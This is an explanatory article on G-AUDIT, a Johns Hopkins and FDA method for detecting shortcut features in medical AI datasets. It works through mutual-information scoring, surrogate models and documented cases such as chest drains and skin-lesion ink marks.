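# G-AUDIT: the Johns Hopkins and FDA tool for finding hidden bias in medical AI datasets

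## What G-AUDIT is and the problem it addresses

G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing) is a method for finding hidden flaws in the datasets used to train and test medical AI. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, announced it in July 2026 and published the study in the journal npj Digital Medicine, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026). The university's news release, which Targeted News Service carried on July 24, gives the purpose as improving "the reliability of artificial intelligence in clinical settings".

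G-AUDIT takes the input data a model would receive (an image, a passage of text or a row of measurements), the labels the model should learn to predict, and attributes recorded for each sample, such as the patient's age, the clinic or the camera. It ranks those attributes by the risk that a model will use them in place of medical evidence. The ranking is based on each attribute's utility, which is how much information it provides about the label, and its detectability, which is how well a model can infer it from the input data.

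Most existing checks examine a finished model. A team can run G-AUDIT earlier, while preparing the data, and can use it on both training and test data.

The method took about three years to reach its published form. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) introduced the two measurements for medical images and tried them on photographs of skin lesions, first with artifacts the team had planted and then with the dataset's own attributes. In a March 2025 preprint, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) named the method G-AUDIT and extended it beyond images. All six authors listed Johns Hopkins as their institution. The June 2025 revision has eight authors, and three of them (Adarsh Subbaswamy, Mohammad Mehdi Farhangi and Nicholas Petrick) appear under the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health. Farhangi and Petrick had already co-written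 the 2023 paper. In the revision, Drenkow and colleagues report audits of skin images, doctors' notes and intensive-care records. The journal paper came out in July 2026. Its senior researcher is Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins, the last-named author on all the earlier versions.

### How a model comes to rely on the wrong feature

A typical diagnostic model learns from a training set, a large collection of labeled samples that its developer assembles. For skin cancer, a sample might be a photograph of a mole, labeled "malignant" or "benign". The model that learns to predict this label is called the task model. It is, in effect, a very long formula with adjustable numbers. The training program runs a photograph through the formula, compares the output with the label, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the outputs match the labels for most of the training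 set.

In this procedure, the model can use any pattern of pixels that reduces the error, whether or not it has anything to do with disease. The pattern could be the ragged edge of a melanoma or the millimetre marks on a ruler that a clinician laid beside it. "We have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction," Unberath says in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no medical connection to it, so it can fail elsewhere.

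Developers check their models by holding back some samples as a test set, running the trained model on them and computing a score. A common score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. This check can miss the shortcut if the developer splits the test set off from the same collection as the training set. The test set then contains the same clinics, cameras and rulers, so the shortcut works just as well on it.

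Unberath's team illustrates this with skin images from two clinics, one that mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer and a general dermatology practice where cancer was much rarer. The clinics used different cameras, and the high-risk clinic often placed a ruler in the picture to track a lesion's growth. The description fits HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 skin images from two sites that Pavlak and colleagues audited in 2023.

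A hypothetical example shows how well a model can score using only such a cue. Suppose each clinic supplies 1,000 photographs, of which 600 are malignant at the cancer clinic and 100 at the general practice. A model ignores the skin and gives a high score to every photograph from the cancer clinic's camera and a low score to the rest. The high score goes to 600 of the 700 malignant photographs (86%) and 400 of the 1,300 benign ones (31%). If you draw one malignant and one benign photograph at random, the malignant one scores higher 59% of the time and the two tie 36% of the time, so the AUC is 0.59 plus half of 0.36, or 0.77. A new test set from the same two clinics will also give about 0.77. At a third clinic, where every photograph comes from one camera, all the scores are equal and the AUC is 0.5.

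A real model would use both the camera and genuine signs of cancer, so it would lose only part of its accuracy when moved to a new setting, and the loss would be harder to notice. "You have just created health disparity," Unberath told The Jerusalem Post, describing a patient with a smartphone, whose photo would have no ruler and whose camera would give no clue about cancer.

The researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to solve arithmetic problems in the early twentieth century by tapping out the answers with a hoof. Hans was responding to his handler's body language, but people inferred from his correct answers that he could count. Researchers can make a similar mistake when a model achieves a high AUC on a test set from the same source as its training data. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and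 colleagues reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

### Documented shortcuts

The best-studied medical case concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that other researchers had trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The labels came from the text of radiology reports and were not checked against each image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that they include positive labels on images taken after treatment.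 A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, and then marked which pneumothorax cases in the test set had one.

The overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published figure for this type of model. It was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Positive predictive value, the share of a model's alarms that are correct, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. The overall AUC mostly reflected the cases with a drain because they made up 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set. The model did worst on patients without a drain, who most needed a diagnosis because they were untreated and the condition can be fatal.

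These figures do not fully prove that the model was relying on the drain, since untreated lungs might be harder to read. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that models do this. The researchers trained models on ChestX-ray14 and on a second public collection, CheXpert, and found consistently higher pneumothorax scores for X-rays with a drain, even among patients who had no pneumothorax. The 80% figure is less certain. Fewer than half of the pneumothorax cases had a drain in the annotations that Olesen and colleagues used for ChestX-ray14, some of which were made by non-experts, and the researchers warn that the studies disagree.

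The mascara example in press coverage of G-AUDIT comes from outside medicine. Its likely source is *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?* (Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer, 2017), which tested claims that software could tell a person's gender from iris texture. Earlier papers had reported accuracies as high as 96.67%. Kuehlkamp and colleagues examined 3,000 near-infrared eye images from 750 men and 750 women, and found visible cosmetics in just over 60% of the women's images and none of the men's. Mascara darkens the image, and a rule based only on average brightness could separate men from women wearing make-up more than 60% of the time, but it did no better than chance for women without make-up.

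They then trained neural networks only on men and on women who wore makeup. Accuracy was 88% when the network received the whole eye and 64% when it received the iris alone. In a further experiment, they removed the iris texture and supplied only the outline of the area covered by lids and lashes. The network still did about as well as one given the iris. ICT&health reports that the model relied primarily on mascara. Kuehlkamp and colleagues argue more cautiously that when many of the women wear mascara, it is hard to know how much of the accuracy comes from the iris.

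Their paper also shows how a test set can overstate accuracy. Average accuracy was 77% on a dataset where the same people could appear in both training and test images, and 61% on one where they could not. The network trained on the first dataset had apparently learned to recognise individuals.

For skin cancer, the documented shortcut is the ink that clinicians draw around a lesion. The Jerusalem Post describes a model that had learned to link these markings with malignancy and produced 40% more false positives when they were present. The newspaper gives no baseline, so it is unclear whether the false-positive rate rose by 40 percentage points or by 40% of its earlier value. Published research supports the direction of the effect. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a model for telling moles from melanomas that upgraded several benign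 moles because of ink on the nearby skin. The model's specificity, the share of benign cases it correctly clears, dropped significantly.

Some hospitals place an identifying token in the field of view of a chest X-ray. Drenkow and colleagues use this as their first example of a shortcut in images, though they give no figures. The token may occupy only a handful of pixels, but if one hospital contributes most of the cases of some disease, those pixels are enough to predict it.

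### Two meanings of "bias"

In medical AI, "bias" often means that a model works better for some groups of patients than for others. Harvard Medical School uses the word this way to describe cancer-diagnosis models that performed unequally across demographic groups when analysing tissue samples. One well-known cause is unbalanced training data. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, explains that a tool trained on skewed data will perform better for the group it was trained on. A good overall score can hide this gap, as it hid the missed pneumothoraces.

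The other meaning of bias, and the one G-AUDIT directly addresses, is reliance on irrelevant features. A model can be biased in this sense without treating any group of patients worse, for instance if a ruler causes errors equally often in every group. But shortcuts can also produce unequal performance, as the chest drain example shows.

Researchers had known for some years that models for detecting pneumothorax (collapsed lung) perform differently for men and women, even when the training set contains equal numbers of each. They had looked for an anatomical reason, but an earlier study had ruled out breast shadows, an obvious candidate. Olesen and colleagues looked at chest drains. In CheXpert, about half of both the men and the women with a pneumothorax had a drain. Among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women had one. All else equal, a model that treats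 a drain as a sign of pneumothorax will raise more false alarms among the men.

Olesen and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring the AUC for each sex twice. On test images with the natural mix of drains, the difference between men and women was statistically significant (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand tries). When they equalised the share of drains between the sexes, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). They conclude that the shortcut causes a large part of the gap. The non-significant result does not show that the gap disappeared, and they acknowledge that the men and women may also have differed in their other illnesses, which they did not investigate. Still, this direct test helps explain a gap that balancing the training set by sex had failed to remove, and that could arise even if the model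 never used the patient's sex.

The same study found a possible second case in atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where the model may have relied on the cables of a heart monitor. Among patients without the condition, cables were visible in 95% of images from the group on which the model did worst and 10% from the group on which it did best. Among patients with the condition, the pattern reversed, with cables in 50% of images from the worst group and 99% from the best. This pattern would be expected if the model were using cables as a sign of disease. The evidence is weaker than for the drains because it rests on 100 images per group that the researchers, who are not radiologists, labelled themselves.

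A gap in performance between groups does not always mean that a model is using a shortcut. One group may have too few training examples or less accurate labels, or its disease may be harder to see. The gap may also result from how performance is measured. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* warns that a model can appear to treat groups unequally because the groups differ in which conditions they have.

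Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would automatically find shortcuts such as chest drains and X-ray watermarks, which researchers had previously found by inspecting images. It can do this only if someone has recorded the drain or the watermark as an attribute. In ChestX-ray14, nobody had done so until a radiologist noticed the pattern and added the information by hand. Some features are even harder to record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes failures caused by properties of the image signal itself. These properties do not appear in clinical records, so a comparison of recorded categories will miss the failures.

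## Choosing attributes and measuring their link to the diagnosis

Utility takes less computation than G-AUDIT's other measurement because an auditor can calculate it from the labels and recorded attributes alone, without training a model. But the result depends on several decisions made beforehand, and each can hide a shortcut or make a harmless attribute look dangerous. The settings described here come from the June 2025 preprint unless another version is named.

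### Fixing the label and listing the attributes

Each audit covers one label. For the skin images, Drenkow and colleagues merged the diagnostic categories of the 25,331 training images in the public ISIC 2019 collection into two, malignant and benign. Merging can only remove information, so it may hide a link between an attribute and a specific diagnosis. If one camera took nearly all the pictures of an uncommon but harmless condition, the camera would be a strong clue to that condition but a weak clue to malignancy, and an audit of the two-way label might not flag it. A team that later trains a model to name the exact condition has to calculate utility again.

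The auditor also has to decide what counts as one sample. HAM10000, the two-site skin collection in the 2023 study, often contains several photographs of the same lesion. Pavlak and colleagues removed the repeats, which cut the collection from 10,015 images to 7,387. If they had kept them, a lesion photographed six times would have counted six times towards the apparent link between its clinic and cancer.

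The next step is to list the attributes. G-AUDIT counts both facts about a person and technical details, such as the X-ray machine used, as attributes. Much of the literature limits the term to facts about a person, as do Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, who class technical details as metadata. The skin audit covered age, sex, skin color, the lesion's place on the body, the year of collection, and the height and width of the image file. The audit of doctors' notes covered only the patient's sex and race and the clinical specialty. The intensive-care audit covered 40 attributes, including ethnicity, insurance, treatments such as ventilation, and missing measurements.

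An auditor who doesn't yet have a list of attributes could use the taxonomy in *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025), a review of medical imaging datasets. It separates patient features, such as body mass index, tissue density and the usual demographics, from environmental features. Environmental features can be visible objects, such as drains, pen marks and text overlays, or effects of the imaging process, such as noise and motion, which may be invisible.

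Scanner settings belong on the list too, and they are often easy to get because the scanner writes them into each image file's header. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) describes projects that collect tube current and reconstruction diameter for CT scans and probe frequency for ultrasound. Doctors choose some of these settings with a diagnosis in mind. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, a study of 13 clinical datasets covering 207,487 patients, gives the example that patients whose doctors already suspect interstitial lung disease may get a scan protocol designed to confirm it, while other patients get a generic screening protocol. A model could then learn to detect the doctor's suspicion from the protocol.

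It seems better to score attributes that have a proper medical connection to the disease than to leave them out. Age, for example, is a risk factor for skin cancer, but it can also indicate which clinic a patient attended if one clinic's patients are older. Pavlak and colleagues skipped age, sex and the lesion's location when they ranked the concerns in HAM10000, because these attributes are clinically relevant. The later skin audit scored all three.

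### Bins, rare categories and gaps

Utility is based on mutual information, which is easiest to calculate for categories, so the auditor divides continuous values into bins. Drenkow and colleagues divided age into 18 five-year bands and binned image height, image width and year in a similar way. Wide bins can hide a sharp change. For example, a band from 15 to 19 mixes children with adults, whom many hospitals send to different departments with different equipment. If a clinic replaces its camera in June, a calendar-year bin will combine images from both cameras. Very narrow bins contain so few patients that the cancer rate in each is largely due to chance.

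For the intensive-care data, the researchers set the number of bins using a standard formula, the Freedman-Diaconis rule. It makes each bin's width twice the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) divided by the cube root of the number of samples. With all 34,386 patient records, each bin would be about a sixteenth of the interquartile range. The rule removes one arbitrary choice, but it is based only on how the values are spread, not on the label or how hospitals work, so it can still miss a boundary at age 18.

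Rare categories need a similar compromise. In the intensive-care data, Drenkow and colleagues merged or dropped categories with fewer than 100 members, such as the ethnicities Guatemalan and Honduran, to keep enough examples after splitting the data to train and test models. Alderman and colleagues warn that catch-all categories such as "other" can hide the groups inside them. If two merged groups have very different death rates, the merged category has a rate in between, and the attribute's link to the label weakens.

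The same audit turned each remaining category into a yes-or-no attribute. "Medicaid", for example, compares Medicaid patients with everybody else. This makes the results easy to read, but the full insurance variable carries at least as much information about the label as any of the five attributes made from it, and could carry more.

How to handle incomplete records is probably the most consequential of these choices. In the skin audit, the researchers excluded every image with any missing attribute. This can skew the results unless values are missing at random, and often they are not. In *OpenBrain* (2026), a collection of brain MRI scans with computer-generated labels, the cases flagged because their labels look less reliable have more missing entries for age and health status, and a larger share of them come from people marked as ill. Dropping incomplete records from such a collection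 would probably leave an auditor with a healthier group than the one the model trains on. Alderman and colleagues add that records from underserved populations are more likely to be incomplete, and that curators sometimes remove people who do not fit the available categories, such as patients whose gender is not recorded as male or female.

In the worst case, excluding incomplete images can remove all variation in the attribute that matters. If one of two clinics never records skin color, only images from the other clinic remain. The utility of "clinic" then falls to zero, even though the developer trains the model on images from both.

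In the intensive-care audit, 12 of the 40 attributes record whether a value such as temperature, potassium or bilirubin is missing. A missing blood test can be informative, since a doctor may have seen no reason to order it, or the hospital may not order it routinely. Drenkow and colleagues point out that differences in test-ordering protocols can leave information about the clinical site in the data.

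### Entropy and mutual information

With the categories fixed, the auditor measures how much each attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H. For a label Y it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of samples with label y and the sum runs over all the labels. The unit is the bit. A label split evenly between malignant and benign has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label that is always benign has an entropy of 0, because there is nothing left to guess.

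H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. To find it, the auditor calculates the entropy separately for each value of the attribute and averages the results, giving more weight to values with more samples. Mutual information is the difference:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A).

In an invented dataset of 1,000 skin images, two clinics supply 500 each. Malignant lesions appear in 300 images from clinic 1 and 100 from clinic 2. The overall malignancy rate is 40%, so H(Y) is 0.971 bits. Within clinic 1 the rate is 60%, which also gives 0.971 bits, since entropy is the same for a 60/40 split as for a 40/60 one. Within clinic 2 the rate is 20%, which gives 0.722 bits. The clinics supply equal numbers of images, so H(Y|A) is the simple average, 0.846 bits. The mutual information is 0.971 − 0.846, or about 0.125 bits, so knowing the clinic removes roughly 13% of the uncertainty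 about the diagnosis.

If both clinics instead have the same cancer rate, with 200 malignant images each, the overall rate is still 40%, the entropy within each clinic is 0.971 bits, and the mutual information is zero. Even if the two cameras produce visibly different images, identifying the camera would not help a model predict the diagnosis.

Mutual information is an average over the whole dataset, so a rare cue scores low even if it is perfectly reliable. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 images show a particular ink mark and that all 10 are malignant. The mark's mutual information with the diagnosis is only about 0.013 bits, roughly a ninth of the figure for the clinic in the first version of the example. An auditor who looks only at the top of the ranking could miss this cue.

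### Correcting for chance and for the number of categories

Raw mutual information favors attributes with many categories. An image's serial number is an extreme case. Each number occurs only once, so knowing it leaves no uncertainty about the label. Its mutual information therefore equals the label's full entropy, 0.971 bits, even though a model could not use the number to diagnose a new patient.

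Less extreme attributes have a milder form of the same problem. In a finite sample, the cancer rate will differ a little between categories by chance, and each difference adds to the measured mutual information. Under a standard approximation, the amount expected by chance is about 0.0007 bits for 1,000 images split equally between two clinics. For 100 cameras that took 10 images each, it is roughly 0.07 bits, more than half the real effect of the clinic in the example.

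Drenkow and colleagues therefore adjust for chance and for the entropies of the two variables, citing work by the computer scientists Vinh, Epps and Bailey. The usual form of that adjustment is

adjusted MI = (MI − expected MI) / (upper limit − expected MI),

where "expected MI" is the value that would arise by chance. An attribute unrelated to the label scores about zero, and can score slightly below it. The upper limit puts attributes on a common scale, and there are several accepted choices for it, including the larger of the entropies H(A) and H(Y), the smaller of them, or their average. The preprint does not name the one it uses, and the 2023 paper leaves the details to its supplement. Drenkow and colleagues do mention that normalized utility is 1.0 when the attribute and the label are identical, but that is true of all three choices, because the two entropies are then equal.

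The choice of limit hardly matters for the two clinics. H(A) is 1 bit and H(Y) is 0.971, so the adjusted score is between 0.124 and 0.128 whichever limit the auditor picks. The choice matters much more for attributes with many categories. If 20 cameras took 50 images each, and eight photographed only malignant lesions and twelve only benign ones, the camera would determine the label completely. Its score would be 1.0 if the limit were the smaller entropy, about 0.36 if it were the average and about 0.22 if it were the larger. The skin audit ranks age, which has 18 categories, alongside sex, so reproducing its order requires knowing which limit the researchers used.

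Drenkow and colleagues add bootstrap confidence intervals to show how much a score might vary with the sample. The bootstrap draws many new datasets at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score each time. It accounts only for sampling error and cannot correct for a bad choice of bins or for records the auditor has already excluded.

### What a single attribute can miss

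A score of zero is reassuring only under the faithfulness assumption, which holds that causally connected variables will also be statistically associated because separate influences do not happen to cancel out. The preprint says that if A and Y are related, their mutual information is above zero. Pavlak and colleagues state the converse, that mutual information above zero means a causal relationship exists. That relationship need not run from the attribute to the diagnosis. Clinic 1, for example, has more cancer because people at high risk go there. This makes little difference for an audit, since a model can exploit the association however it arose. Drenkow and colleagues say that utility establishes that a relationship exists, but not its direction.

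Cancellation is a more practical worry, because G-AUDIT scores attributes one at a time. In an invented dataset, two clinics each have a new camera and an old one. Clinic 1 uses the new one for suspicious lesions and the old one for routine checks, while clinic 2 does the reverse.

| | New camera | Old camera |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 250 malignant | 250 benign |
| Clinic 2 | 250 benign | 250 malignant |

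Suppose half the images from each clinic are malignant, as are half from each camera, but the clinic and camera together determine every label. Each attribute has zero utility on its own, while the two together provide a full bit of information about the diagnosis. A model that could recognize both from the image would score perfectly without using any features of the skin, and auditing the two attributes separately would not reveal the problem.

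Such an exact balance is unlikely in real data, but a near balance is enough to cause problems. If the malignancy rate were 52% at one clinic and 48% at the other, the utility of the clinic would be about 0.001 bits, hardly more than chance would produce in 1,000 images. Similarly, Alderman and colleagues say that the combined effect of characteristics such as age and gender on a person's health may not be predictable from the effect of each one alone.

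The obvious remedy is to treat a combination as a new attribute. "Clinic and camera" would have four values here, and the ordinary calculation would find its utility. But the 40 intensive-care attributes form 780 pairs and 9,880 sets of three, and every combination divides the patients into smaller groups, where chance differences are larger. In practice, an auditor would have to pick the combinations that make clinical sense, such as clinic with camera or department with age.

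When attributes are scored separately, one attribute's score can also reflect another's influence. In the hospital notes that Drenkow and colleagues audited, every patient in obstetrics and gynecology is female. If that department's notes contain stigmatizing language more or less often than other departments' notes, sex will show some utility even if it has no influence of its own. A high score is therefore a reason to check related attributes.

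### Attributes that nobody recorded

The main objection to the method is that it can test only recorded attributes, as the chest drains in ChestX-ray14 illustrate. This limit is more serious when records are poor, and recent reviews suggest that they usually are.

*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 458 tasks from 249 competitions held between 2018 and 2023. Researchers often reuse the datasets from these competitions for years. Only 26% of the tasks reported any information about age, and the data typically came from a single center and two devices. Single-center data is a problem for G-AUDIT because an attribute with only one value always has zero utility. The audit will find no risk from the clinic, but this doesn't show how the model will perform at another hospital.

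The gaps vary by specialty. According to Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, 77% of US brain MRI studies from 2010 to 2020 reported sex, but only 10% reported race and 4% ethnicity. None of the four public fetal ultrasound datasets they list has any demographic information, although both ethnicity and the mother's body mass index can affect the scans or the measurements taken from them. Datasets with a column for sex or gender often do not document which of the two they recorded.

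Records of how the labels were made are scarcer still. *VIDS* (2026) scored the documentation of four well-known public collections, including CheXpert. The average was 29% overall and 8% for provenance, which includes who annotated an image, when and with what tool. The scores are low partly because they are based on a new standard proposed in the same paper, which stresses that no such standard existed when the collections were made. Even so, without a record of who labeled each image, an auditor cannot check whether one annotator's habits have affected the diagnostic labels.

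Some of these gaps are deliberate, because detailed metadata makes it easier to identify patients, even in anonymized data. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues describe a direct conflict between privacy and the information needed to test for bias. A hospital auditing its own data can use details it could never publish, so it may be able to run a better audit than outside researchers.

When an attribute is missing, a proxy may help. In the preprint's audit, the skin collection's metadata did not record the camera, but it did record each image's height and width, which Drenkow and colleagues treat as possible stand-ins for the camera or the clinic. This works if different cameras save images of different sizes, but fails if two clinics own the same camera model or if someone cropped all the images to one size before release. A high score for image size is a useful warning, but the auditor still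 has to find out what explains it. A low score is weaker evidence, because if image size is related to the diagnosis only through the camera, its raw mutual information with the diagnosis can never exceed the camera's and may be much lower.

In the first two-clinic example, suppose the clinic is unrecorded and the auditor has a proxy that identifies it correctly 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the diagnosis. Then 52% of the images assigned to clinic 1 are malignant, against 28% of those assigned to clinic 2. The mutual information drops from 0.125 bits to 0.044, about a third of its true value.

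Software can also infer missing attributes from the images. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 public datasets into a collection of more than 1.1 million skin images, most of which lacked complete demographic data. The researchers trained models on the images that had this information and used them to fill in the rest. Coverage of skin type rose by 97.1 percentage points, so fewer than 3% of the images had it originally. To check the inferred values, the researchers compared them with the judgments of five dermatologists on 150 cases. The dermatologists agreed with the model more than with one another.

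That is good enough to describe who is in a dataset, which was the purpose of the study, but it makes the second half of G-AUDIT circular. That half tests whether a model can infer the attribute from the image, which is bound to be possible if the attribute came from the image. The inferred values may also contain errors related to the disease, for example if a large dark lesion makes the surrounding skin seem darker. The attribute would then appear to have utility that the patient's actual skin type does not have.

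Labeling by hand avoids the circularity but takes expert time, and someone may already have done the work. For HAM10000, Pavlak and colleagues added metadata that other researchers had published separately, and their audit included rulers and ink markings. Such additions are hard to find. Some of CheXpert's creators helped write a detailed description of the dataset after its release, but Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found no link to it from the original dataset. Jiménez-Sánchez's group has started a public database for this kind of material. At publication, it linked 16 datasets of skin lesions and chest X-rays to 24 later findings, including extra annotations and known shortcuts.

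## Testing whether a model could detect the attribute

An attribute with a high utility score can act as a shortcut only if the task model can detect it in the input data, because the model does not receive the attribute itself. If a skin clinic books its most worrying cases in the morning, for example, the time of the appointment predicts cancer. A model could use this only if morning photographs looked different, perhaps because of daylight in the room. If the room has no windows and the lighting never changes, the model cannot detect the appointment time, even though the clinic's records link it to cancer.

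G-AUDIT trains a model to predict each attribute because an auditor can't reliably judge detectability by looking at the images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites research in which neural networks predicted patients' race from several kinds of medical image, even where human experts could see no sign of it.

This section describes the procedure in the June 2025 preprint, but most of the experiments that tested the idea come from the 2023 paper.

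### Predicting the attribute

The model trained for this purpose is called a surrogate model. It receives the same kind of input as the task model but learns to predict the attribute. For the attribute "clinic", it predicts which clinic took a photograph rather than whether the lesion is malignant.

Drenkow and colleagues use cross-validation to get a prediction for every sample from a surrogate that never trained on it. The auditor splits the data into K equal parts, called folds, trains a surrogate on K − 1 of them, and uses it to predict the attribute for each sample in the remaining fold. The auditor repeats this with a fresh surrogate until each fold has been left out once. The auditor can't score a surrogate on the images that trained it, because a large network can memorise the answer for each one. A single held-out test set would also avoid this problem, but most of the dataset would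 then not count towards the result.

In 2023, Pavlak and colleagues split the skin images into three folds of about 2,460 each. They set aside a tenth of each training portion to choose the best version of the surrogate, then ran that version on the held-out fold.

The auditor pools the predictions, written Â, and calculates their mutual information with the recorded values, MI(A;Â). If two clinics supply equal numbers of images and the surrogate correctly identifies each clinic 90% of the time, the result is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. If it is right half the time, the result is zero. Accuracy would be misleading when one value is much more common than the others. For example, if 95% of photographs contain no ruler, a surrogate that always predicts "no ruler" is 95% accurate, but its mutual information is zero.

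Each patient's samples should be kept in the same fold. Otherwise a surrogate could learn to recognise individuals, as a network in the iris study apparently did. For example, it could match a freckled arm to one from the same clinic in the training folds. Pavlak and colleagues kept one photograph per lesion, which removes the most obvious overlap but still allows two lesions from one patient to be in different folds.

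A surrogate may also detect an attribute indirectly. Dartmouth Health, a US hospital system, describes models that predicted from knee X-rays, with surprising accuracy, whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Knee X-rays don't show either habit, but the models could pick up cues such as differences in equipment or clinical site, which happened to vary with the patients' answers. A task model could use those cues too, so an auditor should take a high score seriously, but the attribute to investigate may be the clinical site rather than the patients' diet.

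### When the disease gives the attribute away

Detectability can also give false alarms, and these affect attributes with high utility, which matter most to an audit. For example, suppose the windowless clinic has 1,000 skin images, half malignant and half benign. Morning appointments account for 400 of the malignant images and 100 of the benign ones, so appointment time agrees with the label 80% of the time, even though it leaves no trace in any image.

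A surrogate trained to predict the time of day can still do well by recognising cancer. If it recognises cancer perfectly and predicts "morning" for every malignant lesion and "afternoon" for every benign one, it is right 800 times out of 1,000. The mutual information is then about 0.28 bits, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the time of day is visible in the photographs.

The false alarm disappears when the auditor holds the label fixed. The surrogate predicts "morning" for all 500 malignant lesions, so its predictions don't distinguish the 400 patients who came in the morning from the 100 who didn't. It also makes the same prediction for every benign lesion, so the mutual information within each group is zero. If the surrogate recognised the disease only 90% of the time, it would predict the time of day with 74% accuracy, and the overall mutual information would be 0.17 bits. But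 its mistakes would be unrelated to the appointment time, so the mutual information within each group would still be zero.

Pavlak and colleagues express this as conditional mutual information:

CMI(Â;A|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y).

H(Â|Y) is the uncertainty about the surrogate's prediction when the label is known, and H(Â|A,Y) is the uncertainty that remains when the true attribute is also known. The difference is the mutual information between the prediction and the true attribute within each label group, averaged across groups and weighted by group size.

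Conditioning on the label lowers the highest detectability score an attribute can reach. If the morning photographs carried a visible stamp, a surrogate could read the attribute perfectly, but the label would already have revealed part of it. The unadjusted score could reach at most 0.72 bits if the attribute and label agreed 80% of the time, and 0.08 bits if they agreed 99% of the time, even though the stamp would be just as visible. Pavlak and colleagues normalised their scores and still found that detectability fell as utility rose. It is therefore safest to compare detectability between attributes of similar utility, and a low score for an attribute that nearly determines the label is worth checking.

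### When not to hold the label fixed

Conditioning on the label is right only for some kinds of data. In a skin photograph, the disease affects the image, as when a melanoma produces a ragged edge. Researchers call this the anti-causal case because the model has to predict the cause from its effect. Information about the attribute can reach the image through the disease, and conditioning on the label blocks that route.

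In intensive-care records, by contrast, the data precede the outcome. The inputs describe the patient's first 24 hours, and the label is whether the patient later died. Here the label may be a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Conditioning on a collider can create an association between two unrelated variables.

Drenkow and colleagues explain this with the example of trauma and disease, which raise the death rate by different pathways. The attribute A is whether the patient had trauma wounds, and the input data X contain information about disease. The numbers below are invented. There are 1,000 patients, and trauma and disease each affect 20% of them, independently of each other.

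| | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma and disease | 40 | 30 |
| Trauma only | 160 | 80 |
| Disease only | 160 | 80 |
| Neither | 640 | 16 |

Among all patients, the trauma rate is 20% with or without disease, so disease data alone cannot help a surrogate model predict trauma. Among the 206 patients who died, 80 of the 96 without disease had trauma (83%), because a death without disease usually has another cause. Only 30 of the 110 with disease had trauma (27%). Auditing only the deaths would therefore create an association that lets a surrogate predict trauma from the absence of disease. Disease status would carry about 0.24 bits of information about trauma.

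Drenkow and colleagues don't condition on the label when they expect the data to influence the label. Instead, they directly calculate MI(A;Â), the mutual information between the attribute and its predicted value, using surrogate models trained on data from all patients.

Sometimes the causal direction between the label and the data is hard to establish. In the clinical notes, the label is whether a passage stigmatizes the patient. A doctor's attitude shapes the wording, which suggests conditioning, but annotators assigned the label after reading the passage, which suggests the opposite. The direction can also be unclear for medical images if the label comes from someone who read the same image rather than from an independent test such as a biopsy.

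The preprint reports the audit both with and without conditioning. For the notes, the two sets of scores differed little, so the ranking did not depend on which was used. When the scores do disagree, a score that is high only without conditioning may come from the surrogate recognising the disease, whereas one that is high only with conditioning may come from a collider. Someone who knows how the data were produced has to decide which explanation fits.

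### One surrogate or one for each label

An auditor can hold the label fixed either when training the surrogates or when calculating the score. In 2023, Pavlak and colleagues trained each surrogate on data from all the labels and conditioned on the label when they calculated the score. In the preprint, Drenkow and colleagues split the data by label before training, so one surrogate trains only on malignant lesions and another only on benign ones. The auditor then pools both sets of predictions to calculate MI(A;Â).

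A surrogate trained on both malignant and benign lesions can reduce most of its error by recognising cancer, and may never learn a fainter sign of the attribute itself. Training a separate surrogate for each label avoids this, because telling malignant from benign no longer helps. But each surrogate then has fewer examples, which is a serious loss when one label is rare.

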